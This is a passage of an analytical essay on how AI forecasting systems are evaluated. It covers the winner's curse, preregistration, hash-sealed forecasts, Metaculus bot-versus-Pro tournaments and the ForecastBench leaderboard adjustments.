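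The developer of an AI forecaster could publish a table of every variant's forecast on every question, labeling the variants only by number to keep the prompts secret. For 27 variants and 250 questions, the table would contain only 6,750 probabilities. Anyone with the outcomes and the rival's forecasts could then measure the correlations, run the Reality Check and estimate how much of the lead was luck. The table should include abandoned variants and repeated runs, and the developer should list any questions removed after the forecasts were made.

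A developer unwilling to publish the forecasts could still state the number of tries, which is enough for a Bonferroni correction if the variants were fixed in advance. Yang and Chen point out that the number alone does not show that they were, so they also recommend a record of how the developer chose the variants before seeing any scores. Dates for each variant and each test would provide much of that record.

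The developer could instead freeze the chosen forecaster and test it on new questions. The number of earlier tries would no longer matter, as long as the developer published the new score even if it was disappointing.

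## Preregistration and sealed forecasts

When a developer claims to have frozen a forecaster before testing it, readers have to trust that events happened in that order. Preregistration replaces some of that trust with a dated record. The developer writes down the plan before the outcomes are known and deposits it where nobody can change it unnoticed. The plan can fix four things, each of which prevents a different kind of selection.

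| Fixed in advance | What the record should contain | Selection it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Every probability, with its date | Changing or replacing a forecast after the outcome |
| Forecaster | Model version, prompt, tools, number of runs and how they combine | Reporting the variant, run or checkpoint that happened to score best |
| Question set | The questions, or a rule for generating them, plus rules for exclusions | Dropping misses or picking a favorable category |
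| Analysis | Scoring rule, rival, dates and one primary comparison | Picking a flattering metric, rival or period |

Fixing one choice in advance leaves the others open. A developer could lock in 500 forecasts and later report only the 250 that went well, or fix the questions but compare the results with whichever crowd of forecasters did worst.

Exclusion rules matter a lot because removing even a few questions can make a forecaster look better than it is. In the earlier example, the forecaster is exactly as good as the crowd on 250 questions, and the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the developer removes the 5% of questions on which the forecaster did worst relative to the crowd, perhaps because their wording now seems ambiguous, the forecaster will appear about 0.016 better than the crowd. That is nearly as much as the developer would gain by picking the best of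 27 independent variants.

Legitimate exclusions can also be large. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the written reasoning of human forecasters in an old tournament. The study kept only first explanations of at least ten words on yes-or-no questions, which cut 424,764 explanations to 55,463. These filters were in the preregistered plan, so readers need not wonder whether the researchers tried several cutoffs.

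Even when questions are fixed in advance, someone may still have to decide which results answer them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) asked language models without internet access to predict the results of economics experiments. Its findings cover only results that matched the preregistered questions closely enough, and the paper acknowledges that this matching could add noise. A person who does the matching without seeing the forecasts may still add noise, but can't choose matches to favor one forecaster.

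The preregistered prompt study by Schoenegger and colleagues is a good example of the detail required about the forecaster itself. It lists dated model versions, a temperature setting of zero to reduce randomness, and a rule against rerunning questions that a model refused to answer.

### How to seal a forecast

The simplest way to fix a forecast is to publish it. But a company may not want to give its forecasts away, and rivals could copy them. A cryptographic commitment lets the developer keep the forecasts secret now and prove later what they were:

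1. The developer puts all the forecasts in a file, together with the rest of the plan.
2. The developer adds a long random string to the file.
3. A program applies a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different result.
4. The developer publishes the 64 characters through an outside service that records the date.
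5. After the outcomes are known, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can run the same function and check that the characters match.

The random string keeps the forecasts secret. Without it, someone who knew the file's format could guess its contents. A whole-number percentage for one event has only 101 possible values, so a computer could hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which matched. To cheat in step 5, the developer would need a second file with the same hash, and SHA-256 was designed to make finding one infeasible.

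The outside date in step 4 is easy to neglect. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a study of how networks of language models come to agree on claims, wrote its predictions to files before the corresponding experiments and recorded their hashes. The paper states that these are local records, not entries in a third-party registry. A local hash can show that a file matches the recorded version, but the researchers control the clock and the repository, so readers must trust them about the date.

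### Many envelopes

A commitment proves that a forecast existed on a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Ten yes-or-no events have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations of outcomes. Someone with no forecasting ability could write down all 1,024, commit to each with a separate hash, wait for the events and reveal only the one with ten correct answers, which would have a matching hash and a genuine date.

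Getting a very good record takes far fewer envelopes than getting a perfect one:

| Envelopes sealed | Correct answers guaranteed in the best envelope |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 of 10 |
| 32 | 8 of 10 |
| 128 | 9 of 10 |
| 1,024 | 10 of 10 |

With two envelopes, one with yes for all ten events and one with no for all ten, at least one is always at least half right. The larger sets of envelopes use a Hamming code, a set of 16 guesses for seven events chosen so that one of them always has at most one mistake. Pairing each of the 16 with all eight possible guesses for the other three events gives 128 envelopes, one of which always has at most one mistake across all ten events. Pairing each only with "all yes" and "all no" reduces the number of envelopes to 32, but the best one may then have two mistakes.

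An honest developer can run into a milder form of this problem. A team might seal forecasts from 27 variants to learn which works best, and then announce the top score. The winner's curse would inflate that score as much as if the team had not sealed the forecasts.

One remedy is a public count of every commitment, including those the developer never opens. If a developer sealed ten sets of guesses for ten evenly balanced events, the chance that one would be perfect is at most 10/1,024, or about 1%, so a perfect set would still be impressive. With 200 sets, the chance is at most about 20%. The count is meaningful only if the registry stops people from entering under several names and requires them to open the whole file, because a single file could contain all 1,024 possible sets.

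The other remedy is for the developer to name one primary entry before any outcome is known. The developer can still seal any number of other variants, but those serve as secondary results, and the primary entry is tested at the usual 5% significance level with no correction for them. This works best when an organizer accepts only one primary entry from each developer, since otherwise a developer could name a different one in each of several registries.

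Publishing several versions openly also helps, even without designating one as the main forecast. Before the American elections of November 2026, Ebanks, Katz and King published three versions of a statistical model's forecast in *ElectIt*. One used only information from before the campaign, another added a national poll measure, and a third used all available polls. They promised to summarize the model's performance once all the races were decided. If someone later quoted only the best of the three, readers could see the other two. Quoting only the best could also overstate the model's accuracy only modestly, because there are just three versions and they share a model.

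### Whether researchers keep to their plans

A registered plan restrains a researcher only if someone compares it with the final paper. The most detailed example comes from Australia's electricity market, where prices occasionally jump within minutes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a language model could improve forecasts of these spikes by reading the market operator's notices (*Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, 2026). The language model only extracted information from the notices, and a separate statistical model produced the probabilities.

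The team developed the system on data up to July 2024, apart from some newer price data, and set aside August 15 to October 17, 2026 for the test. They froze and hashed a protocol, then opened the test data once. It contained three hypotheses, each about whether the language model's information would lower the Brier score:

| Forecast horizon | Compared with | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
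| 60 minutes | A model using only numbers | 0.09% worse |
| 60 minutes | The same notices read by fixed rules | Not tested |
| 24 hours | A similarly refitted model without text | 0.37% better (95% interval: 9.74% worse to 1.39% better) |

The team planned to run the second comparison only if the first succeeded. The first failed, so they skipped the second. Ordering tests this way limits false alarms without a Bonferroni correction, because if the first hypothesis is false, a researcher gets to the second test only after a false alarm, which has a 5% chance.

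Lin and colleagues also followed the protocol where a slightly different choice looked reasonable. A frozen rule set how long the system had to wait before using a notice, based on how long notices took to appear online. The rule covered all types of notice and gave a delay of 25 minutes. Counting only the types the system actually read would have given 30, but the researchers kept 25.

Yet the protocol went through 44 amendments, many of them prompted by development results or by a review of the procedure for opening the test data. The 24-hour hypothesis was itself added late, after the development data had looked promising. Using development data to form hypotheses is legitimate, and the team reports that neither its lead author nor its software had read any test prices before the final freeze. But readers can't check this, because the test was retrospective, the prices were available for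 download, and the protocol was not in a public registry.

The protocol was careful, but few price spikes occurred that spring. The test covered 30,720 combinations of time and region at each horizon, and only five spikes began, on three days. The team concluded that the test neither established nor ruled out a benefit at 24 hours. One frozen rule required the team to attribute a non-significant improvement of this kind mainly to recalibration, though a later analysis could not separate recalibration from better discrimination between risky and safe periods.

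Karvetski and colleagues' plan fixed the main analysis and allowed follow-up analyses if the main one succeeded. It did succeed, as the language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.06 for older methods of text analysis. They then ran three follow-up studies, which deserve less confidence than the main result because the plan did not specify them. An appendix sets out how the paper corresponds to the plan.

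These examples can't show how often researchers depart from their plans, because both teams volunteered the information and the most worrying departures go unreported.

### Bright Line Watch's published forecasts

The largest recent set of open forecasts from commercial AI forecasters concerns American democracy. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, chose 39 questions about possible threats, such as mass pardons or a refusal to enforce court orders. Metaculus hosts them as the *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, with $10,000 in prizes. Each question has one version for 2025–2026 and another for 2027–2028.

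Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares the Metaculus crowd's forecasts with those of three AI forecasters: Mantic, FutureSearch and Preseen. The comparison covers 26 questions for the first period that were still open when the AI systems made their forecasts, and 38 for the second. A survey of 568 political scientists in July 2026 added expert forecasts for six questions.

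The groups disagreed sharply on some of the six questions. The crowd gave a 17% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. The experts gave 14%, after an adjustment for their past pessimism, and the AI forecasters gave 26% to 42%. The crowd gave a 45% chance that an official would direct law enforcement not to enforce a federal court order in 2027–2028, and nobody else went above 24%.

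The forecasts are published before the outcomes, so they cannot be changed afterward, and the AI companies could not pick favorable questions because the political scientists chose them. The blog post *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* raises the possibility that whoever selects the questions introduces bias. Such bias could also affect the ranking, because the AI forecasters differ in how much trouble they expect. For 2027–2028, FutureSearch's probabilities imply that about 16 of the 38 events will happen, Mantic's 13 and Preseen's 12. A list with many likely events would therefore favor FutureSearch.

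According to Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Mantic made its forecasts on June 16, Preseen made its yes-or-no forecasts on July 8, and FutureSearch made its forecasts between July 7 and 27. The crowd's forecasts are from August 11, so the crowd had up to eight weeks more news than Mantic.

The July report also doesn't specify how the forecasts will be scored. Comparing the crowd with each AI forecaster, the AI mean and the AI median, over two periods and under two scoring rules, gives at least 20 possible main results. Bright Line Watch could still announce a primary comparison before most of the outcomes are known.

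Very few of the outcomes were known at the last published check, on August 19, 2026. Of the 26 questions for 2025–2026, two had resolved "yes", Metaculus had annulled one, and 23 were still open. Most of the open questions can't resolve "no" until the end of December. None of the questions for 2027–2028 could have resolved.

The two questions that resolved did so because the AI forecasters had found evidence that the events had already happened. One was about whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign. Preseen gave 100%, FutureSearch 99% and the crowd 7%. FutureSearch pointed out that Nancy Lacore, a recently retired vice admiral, had filed in January to run for Congress. The other question was about a government contract worth over $100 million for a company that had donated to a group linked to the president. Preseen gave 97%, FutureSearch 92% and the crowd 13%. FutureSearch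 cited a qualifying contract.

Finding this evidence is a useful skill, but a score based on these two questions would be badly misleading. Preseen, FutureSearch or both also gave high probabilities on four other questions because of past events, but Bright Line Watch did not think the evidence was enough to recommend a "yes", and those questions stayed open. The table shows average Brier scores with and without these four questions, assuming all four eventually resolve "no".

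| Forecaster | Two resolved questions | All six, if the other four resolve "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Preseen | 0.0005 | 0.38 |
| FutureSearch | 0.003 | 0.32 |
| Mantic | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.81 | 0.32 |

Preseen would drop from first place to last. When a forecaster correctly spots that an event has happened, the question resolves at once, but when it wrongly believes the event has happened, the question may stay open for months. This is another case of survivorship bias. Sealing the forecasts does not prevent it, but a preregistered plan could, by scoring all the questions in a period together after the period ends.

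The questions for 2027–2028 will test foresight better, since no past event can settle them. The crowd and the median AI forecast had a correlation of 0.88 on these questions, compared with 0.30 on the 2025–2026 questions, so probably much of the disagreement on the 2025–2026 questions was about how to read the rules.

### When the model changes before the answers arrive

Long-range tests can outlast the AI forecasters they evaluate. By the time the 2027–2028 questions have all resolved, the forecasts will be about two and a half years old, and the companies will probably have replaced the models that made them. Tests with short questions can also take too long. Detecting a gap as small as the one in spring 2026 would take nearly seventeen Metaculus seasons, or more than five years at three seasons a year.

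A sealed forecast remains valid after the model that made it is retired, but a customer in 2029 will care little about how a 2026 model performed. Developers can instead register a procedure that includes model updates. For example, a developer might commit to switching to the provider's newest general model on the first day of each month, then running every open question five times with the same prompt and search tools. The score then applies to the procedure as a whole and gives some evidence of how the developer's future versions are likely to perform.

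A developer can look at the results so far and rewrite the prompt by judgment rather than by a mechanical rule, because the answers to old questions don't reveal the answers to new, unrelated ones. This works as long as every forecast was fixed before its outcome and all of them count, including those from versions the developer later abandoned. If the developer can restart the record after each change, the record is again subject to the winner's curse.

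Companies can change a hosted model without changing its name, so registering the name may not establish which version made the forecasts. Dated versions reduce this risk until the provider withdraws them. Developers who need more certainty can run an open-weight model on their own computers and publish a hash of its files. Lin and colleagues ran theirs locally, and it read each notice only once, so they could save and hash what it extracted. Search engines are harder to specify in advance because their results change daily. If the forecasts are sealed before the outcomes are known, an unannounced change makes it less clear which system earned the score, but it doesn't let anyone choose a result afterwards.

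Another objection to freezing a forecaster is that it means deliberately testing an obsolete system. This is a real drawback in a fast-moving field, and I would not expect a company to sell last year's system just to protect an experiment.

Companies can run a frozen version of their forecasting system alongside the updated one. Both versions answer the same questions, and the preregistered plan names one of them as the primary entry. The difference between their scores estimates how much the updates helped.

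## How the Metaculus bot tournaments separate choosing from testing

An outside organizer can enforce much of what bot developers could only promise in a preregistered plan. Since the summer of 2024, Metaculus has run bot tournaments in which it picks the questions, records every forecast before the outcome is known and scores all the bots by the same rule. It then compares the leading bots with Pro forecasters on questions that it did not use to identify those leaders.

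### How a season works

In spring 2026, when 173 bots competed, the procedure was as follows:

1. Each week, Metaculus prepared a batch of questions and picked some of them at random for the Pros to answer too, with a few constraints to space out the schedule.
2. Ten Pros had three days to forecast each of their questions. They could see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see them.
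3. The bots could forecast only in the last 90 minutes of that period. A new question opened to them every two hours, day and night.
4. Each bot submitted its forecast and a written explanation through Metaculus's programming interface, with no person taking part.
5. Metaculus scored whatever forecast was standing when the question closed.

In the first tournament, Metaculus kept each question open to the bots for 24 hours. By spring 2025 it had cut this to two hours, which left bot makers little time to read a question and adjust their bot if they disliked its answer.

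The 2024 rules ban makers from adjusting a bot after previewing its forecasts on open or upcoming questions, which Metaculus regards as "effectively having a human in the loop". Makers may test the bot on questions that have already closed. Metaculus can't watch what people do on their own computers, so the ban depends partly on their honesty. For spring 2026, Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* also required makers to let a staff member inspect their code, but finished code doesn't show how many earlier versions there were.

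Hiding the Pros' forecasts prevents the bots from copying them. In 2024, Metaculus also hid its wider community's forecast while a question was open. But the 2024 rules let bots use any public forecast a person could find, including those on other platforms. A bot's score therefore reflects its own judgment plus any market prices it found, so a good score doesn't show that the bot could forecast well without a human crowd.

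Metaculus also decided which questions to throw out. It annulled 30 of the 327 spring questions (9%), but only one of the 100 Pro questions. Each annulment applied to every bot, so makers couldn't remove their own bots' misses.

### Entry limits and mid-season updates

In 2024, each person or team could enter only one bot. The basic rules for spring 2026 allow one prize-eligible bot per user, which limits prizes but apparently not entries, so a user can get extra tries by entering more bots. Preseen, for example, had two bots in the spring tournament, Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut, which came second and fifth with average peer scores of 18.25 and 18.26.

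If those two bots were equally good and their errors were independent, the higher of their two averages would overstate their skill by about 1.6 points, judging by their published intervals. The overstatement is probably smaller, because the bots are likely to do well on the same questions. This is a small problem as long as both bots stay on the leaderboard under names that show whose they are.

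Makers may also update their bots during a season, and Metaculus encourages this when they have a better idea, so one season's record can cover several versions. According to Metaculus, the winner in the second quarter of 2025, a bot called Panshul42 made by a hobbyist or student, took some of its forecasts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later switched to Sonnet 4. Its maker also replaced the original research tools with a search process of six or seven steps. The final score describes the maker's work over three months better than any one program. The bots that Metaculus runs itself stay the same all season, so their scores are easier to interpret.

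Updating a bot during the tournament doesn't make its comparison with the Pros unfair, because Metaculus draws the Pro questions from each week's batch. A bot that improved in March would have used its improved version from then on, both on the Pro questions and on the rest.

### Choosing the team on separate questions

Metaculus compares teams because single forecasters are noisy. To pick the bot team, it removes every question the Pros were also asked, adds up each bot's peer scores on the rest, and takes the ten bots with the highest totals. In spring 2026 this left 198 scored questions for choosing the team and 99 for testing it. Metaculus calls the first set a "qualification tournament". The Pros had also qualified on other questions, through their past records on the platform.

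On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. On numeric questions, it is the average of their probability distributions.

Choosing bots and testing them on the same 99 questions could have changed the result. A leading bot's average over those questions had a standard error of about 3.6 points. If 20 bots were equally good, the top scorer would appear 6.7 points better than it really was if their errors were independent, and 3.0 points better if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. The effect on a ten-bot team would be smaller, but the spring gap between the teams was only 1.25 points.

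The separation isn't perfect, because both sets of questions come from the same months. If a qualifying question and a Pro question depended on the same election, a bot that guessed the winner would gain on both, and some of its luck would carry over into the test. Metaculus gives related questions less weight, which limits how much one lucky guess can raise a bot's rank. When Metaculus removed those weights as a check, the same ten bots ranked highest.

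### Results against the Pros

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pro team. Negative scores mean that the Pros were ahead.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
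| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

Metaculus lists no result against Pros for fall 2025, although it ran a bot tournament that season.

The bots' improvement is too large to be luck. Their score rose by almost 19 points, or four standard errors, between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. Starting from that quarter exaggerates the improvement because it was the bots' worst season. Metaculus thought at the time that the true score might have been around −15 all along, and the first four results average −14.5. Measured from that average, the improvement is about 13 points, still more than four standard errors.

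A change in the mix of questions doesn't explain it either. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and in 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which were difficult for the bots. But on yes-or-no questions alone, the team's score rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026.

The human standard may have risen during this time. Metaculus suggests that the Pros improved as they got used to working as a team, and notes that they have AI tools to speed up their research. The Pros it asked said that learning from one another had helped more than the tools. A score near zero therefore means that the bots forecast about as well as ten experienced people who cooperate and can use AI, which is harder than matching ten people working alone.

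### Why a small gap doesn't prove equality

Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. A p-value is calculated by assuming the teams are equal, so this doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that they are.

The summer gap of 0.26 points, with p = 0.935, implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 in spring. The summer gap is smaller but noisier, so it is weaker evidence of a close match. If the Pros' true lead had been 3 points, the bots would still have done this well or better about one time in five.

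An analyst who wants to show that two teams are equal must first decide how small a gap counts as equal, then check that the whole interval fits inside that margin. With a margin of 5 points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 60% and 57%, the spring interval just fits and the summer interval doesn't. With a margin of 3 points, neither fits. Picking 5 points after seeing the spring interval would be another form of selection. Metaculus rightly warns readers not to confuse the spring result with a tie.

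Averaging the two seasons, weighted by precision, gives a more precise estimate that puts the bots about 1.0 point behind the Pros, with a 95% interval from 4.1 points behind to 2.1 points ahead. This assumes that the true gap was the same in both seasons and that their errors were independent. A Pro lead of 10 points or more, like those of 2025, is very unlikely to have persisted, but a Pro lead of 3 points or a bot lead of 1 is plausible. The change of about one point between spring and summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

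### Where selection can return

Metaculus removes the winner's curse from its main comparison by using separate questions for choosing bots and testing them. But the published results contain many other comparisons, and a reader or bot maker can pick the most flattering one.

One measure is the number of questions won. In spring, the Pros scored better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If the two sides were equally likely to win each question, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the Pros won clearly by this measure. The average score was close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins. The Pros may simply have given bolder probabilities, since a more confident forecaster tends to win often by a little and sometimes lose by a lot. The average is the better measure because it rewards honest probabilities. Metaculus had used it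 since 2024.

Someone could also choose which question type to headline. The bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions but lost by 5.02 points on multiple-choice questions, of which there were only nine. Metaculus advises against giving these small samples much weight.

Numeric questions have also had a flaw that favors bots. When the answer must be a whole number, such as a count of aircraft deliveries, a bot can easily put all its probability on whole numbers and none in between, while a person drawing the forecast on a screen has to click carefully to do the same. This raises the score without any better knowledge of the outcome. When Metaculus notices the problem, it converts the question to a format that removes the advantage.

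The team's score is also weak evidence about any one bot. For choosing a single forecaster, the top bot's −4.51 is more relevant than the −1.25 for ten bots combined. Metaculus gives no interval for the top bot's score, but one bot's score is probably noisier than a team's, so the bot could be almost as good as the Pros or far behind them.

The four-bot team's spring lead still needs to be tested on new questions. The poor results of very large teams have more support because they appeared in both seasons. In summer, teams of 30 or more did worse than the top ten, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

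Individual rankings can make the bots look better or worse than the team results do. All ten Pros ranked above every bot in the second quarter of 2025, nine did in spring 2026, and only four did that summer. A reporter could accurately write that nine Pros beat every bot in spring, or that two bots beat a Pro. But the lowest-ranked Pro's average was 18.6, with a 95% interval from 10.5 to 26.6, and the two bots' averages of 20.5 and 19.3 were well inside that interval.

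The spring ranking for individuals includes the ten Pros and 173 bots. The top bot came from a much larger group than the top Pro, so its score is more likely to be inflated by luck. Metaculus similarly warns that the chance of ranking someone wrongly grows with the number of individuals, and it treats the team comparison as more rigorous.

Ranking by average instead of by total would also change the order. On the Pro questions, Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.16 (interval 11.2 to 35.1), which would have put it fifth overall, ahead of six of the ten Pros. It ranked 15th because Metaculus ranks by total score and it had answered only 71 of the 99 questions. In the main bot tournament, two bots had averages good enough for the top five but answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. Metaculus uses totals because high averages on few questions are more often due to luck, and to encourage bots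 to answer more questions.

### Do the same bots keep winning?

The two sets of questions can also be used to check whether bots that do well on one set do well on the other. Six of the ten bots that Metaculus chose on the qualifying questions also ranked in the top ten on the Pro questions: GreeneiBot2, Preseen-Atlas, SynapseSeer, Preseen-Chestnut, mmBot and manticAI. If all 173 bots had been equally good, the expected overlap would have been 0.6 bots, and the chance of an overlap of six or more would have been about one in a million.

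This is strong evidence that the bots differ in skill, but many of the 173 were simple or weak, so the leaders had an easy time staying ahead of most of the field. The evidence is much weaker for differences among serious competitors:

| Equally good bots in contention | Expected overlap between the two top tens | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|
| 173 | 0.6 | about 0.0001% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 4% |
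| 20 | 5.0 | 33% |

If about 20 bots were equally good and clearly ahead of the rest, an overlap of six would not be surprising. The scores are consistent with this. The top ten bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points over the whole season, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus found none that clearly stood out. GreeneiBot2 won the tournament and was the best bot on the Pro questions, so it is a sensible choice for anyone who has to pick one, but it may not be the most skilled.

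Some of the overlap may come from reliability rather than forecasting skill. Total scores reward bots that answer nearly every question, and a bot that runs without crashing in one set will probably do so in the other. The two sets also cover the same months, so this test can't show whether a bot will still do well next year.

Comparing seasons gives a tougher test. Three of the ten bots on the team for the second quarter of 2025 (pgodzinai, manticAI and CumulativeBot) were also on the spring 2026 team. Panshul42, which had won in 2025, missed the 2026 team but was the eighth-best bot on the Pro questions. That is far more continuity than chance would produce if all 173 bots were equally skilled. But makers can change everything about a bot except its name between seasons, so the continuity is mostly evidence that some people and companies keep building good bots.

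Bots that their makers leave mostly unchanged tend to fall behind. Metaculus's bot using GPT-4o came fourth in the third quarter of 2024, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in the next three tournaments. Metaculus made small changes to the bot's prompt and search tools between seasons, and OpenAI made small changes to the model, so the decline is an imperfect measure. The bot using OpenAI's o3 came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but was outside the top 20 in spring 2026. Neither bot necessarily became less accurate, because a peer score depends on how well the other bots forecast.

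These results also arrive late. The spring tournament ended on April 15, and Wilson (2026) published the comparison with the Pros, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on September 2. A customer who read it that day learned about bots that were at least four months old, and many of them had probably switched to newer models by then.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete in one ranking for the highest total score. There is no qualifying round, so the same questions are used to choose the winner and to measure the winner's score, and the winner's curse applies in full. In October 2026, AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in that summer's Cup. No AI had won the Cup before. In November, Alexander cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance.

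A win by AI systems is much more impressive when only a few of the serious competitors are AI. The spring 2026 Cup drew 1,130 people, but only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and someone who answers a handful has little chance of winning on total score. Suppose a Cup has 50 serious competitors, all equally skilled. If five of them are AI systems, the chance that AI takes both top places is 0.8%. With ten it is 4%, and with 20 it is 16%.

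Luck may well favor the humans, because the best of 45 people has had more chances at a lucky score than the best of five AI systems. A small group of AI systems could therefore be slightly better on average and still usually fail to win. First and second place suggest that the leading AI systems were better than a typical serious participant that summer, but don't show that they would beat the best people over many Cups.

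The order also changed late in the contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists the standings on August 20. The bot laertes was first with 661 points, two people were second and third with 621 and 588, and the bots cassi and manticAI followed. At least one more AI system must have overtaken both people before the end. If the Cup had ended on August 20, reports would have described a win for one AI, with people close behind.

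AI systems held five of the top ten places on that date, which is better evidence of how well they forecast in general than which forecaster was in first place. De Neufville works with Preseen and so has an interest in AI forecasters doing well, but still calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

Earlier results give some idea of which AI systems are consistently good. Mantic, the company behind manticAI, came eighth in the summer 2025 Cup and fourth in the fall one that year, and its bot was fifth on August 20, 2026. It also made the bot team in the second quarter of 2025 and in spring 2026. This record is more convincing than a single win would be. Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup but was outside the top five in August. Laertes made the bot team in spring but wasn't among the ten best bots on the Pro questions, so its lead in August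 would have been hard to predict from that test.

A bot's rank can change between tournaments even when its model stays the same. Metaculus's simple bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 37th of the 51 most active forecasters in the summer 2025 Cup and 23rd of 42 in the fall. Its successor in spring 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd of 54. None of these ranks was near the top, so the leading AI entrants probably owe much of their success to newer models or better research tools.

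The fall Cup will provide a test on new questions. Metaculus opened it on August 28, 2026, and it runs until January 1, 2027, so the summer winners have no complete later result yet.

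## How ForecastBench's leaderboard handles many submissions

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, also scores AI forecasters on events that haven't happened yet and ranks them against superforecasters. But it has no separate qualifying questions like those in the Metaculus tournaments. Hundreds of entries share one leaderboard, and the same questions determine both which AI system ranks highest and the score that readers compare with the superforecasters'.

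### From submission to ranking

A new round takes place every two weeks. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds set out the timetable in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*:

1. Ten days before the deadline, the Institute draws 500 questions.
2. It publishes them at midnight UTC on the submission date, and teams have until the end of that day to upload their forecasts.
3. One day later, it publishes every team's forecasts.
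4. After 14 days, it begins scoring the questions that have resolved.
5. After 50 days, the entry joins the main ranking, called the tournament leaderboard.

Half of the questions are market questions, which come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series, such as whether a share price will be higher in a month. The overall score is the average of the scores on the two halves. Teams gain little by skipping hard questions, because an entry must cover at least 95% of all questions to appear on the leaderboard, and each missing forecast is scored as a forecast of 50%.

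The Institute waits 50 days because early results are too noisy to rank entries reliably. An entry gets a preliminary ranking once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days. This ranking leaves out market questions, and nearly all the results available that early must come from forecasts made about a week ahead.

### Adjusting for question difficulty

Systems from different rounds answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores are not comparable. ForecastBench therefore adjusts each score:

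adjusted score = Brier score − question difficulty + average difficulty

The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. For example, the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 11, 2026. According to *The copier line*, their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The average difficulty across all rounds was 0.0769, so their adjusted score was 0.0830 − 0.1003 + 0.0769 = 0.0596. This converts to 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6 on the Brier index, where higher is better.

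Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty with a statistical model that splits each score into one part for the forecaster and another for the question. To link the rounds, the model needs forecasters who took part in several of them. For example, GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison between them relied entirely on other models (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). If an older model trailed the superforecasters by three points in 2024, and a newer model beat the older one by two points in a later round, the newer model is estimated to be one point behind the superforecasters. Random errors in both comparisons carry over into that estimate.

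In the Institute's simulations, ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. However, the adjustment gives forecasters too much credit on hard questions. When the market's Brier score is 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's is only about 0.07 higher, but the adjustment subtracts the full difficulty. *The copier line* estimates that correcting this would change the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006.

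Index values from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their lead over the market didn't change. The average difficulty rose by 37%, which lowered everyone's index.

### Multiple and anonymous entries

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds do not mention a limit on entries per team or a procedure for withdrawing an entry, and teams do submit several. In July 2026, three entries from the company Torchcast led the preliminary ranking, and xAI had at least two on the main one. Cassi had an entry called "ensemble_2_crowdadj" on the April leaderboard and one called "Cassi-2026-05-10" in August, so a team can apparently start a new record when it changes its system.

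Teams can also compete anonymously, under code names such as "red-lizard" and "blue-turtle". The tournament leaderboard shows these entries only if the reader turns on "show anonymous teams". In July, Cassi was the only named AI system above the superforecasters on market questions, but an anonymous entry was above them too. Code names can hide the fact that several entries come from one developer.

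An anonymous entry is still much easier to account for than the private variants on Chatbot Arena, because the Institute publishes the entry's forecasts the next day. Anyone who had downloaded the file could score the entry even if it later disappeared from the ranking. *The copier line* used these public files to analyze forecasts from 572 entries, when the tournament leaderboard listed 273.

Because forecasts are due before the outcomes are known, a team that runs 100 variants on the submission day can't upload only the one that will turn out best. To benefit from luck across variants, it has to upload several and later draw attention to the one that scored best.

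### What future questions prevent

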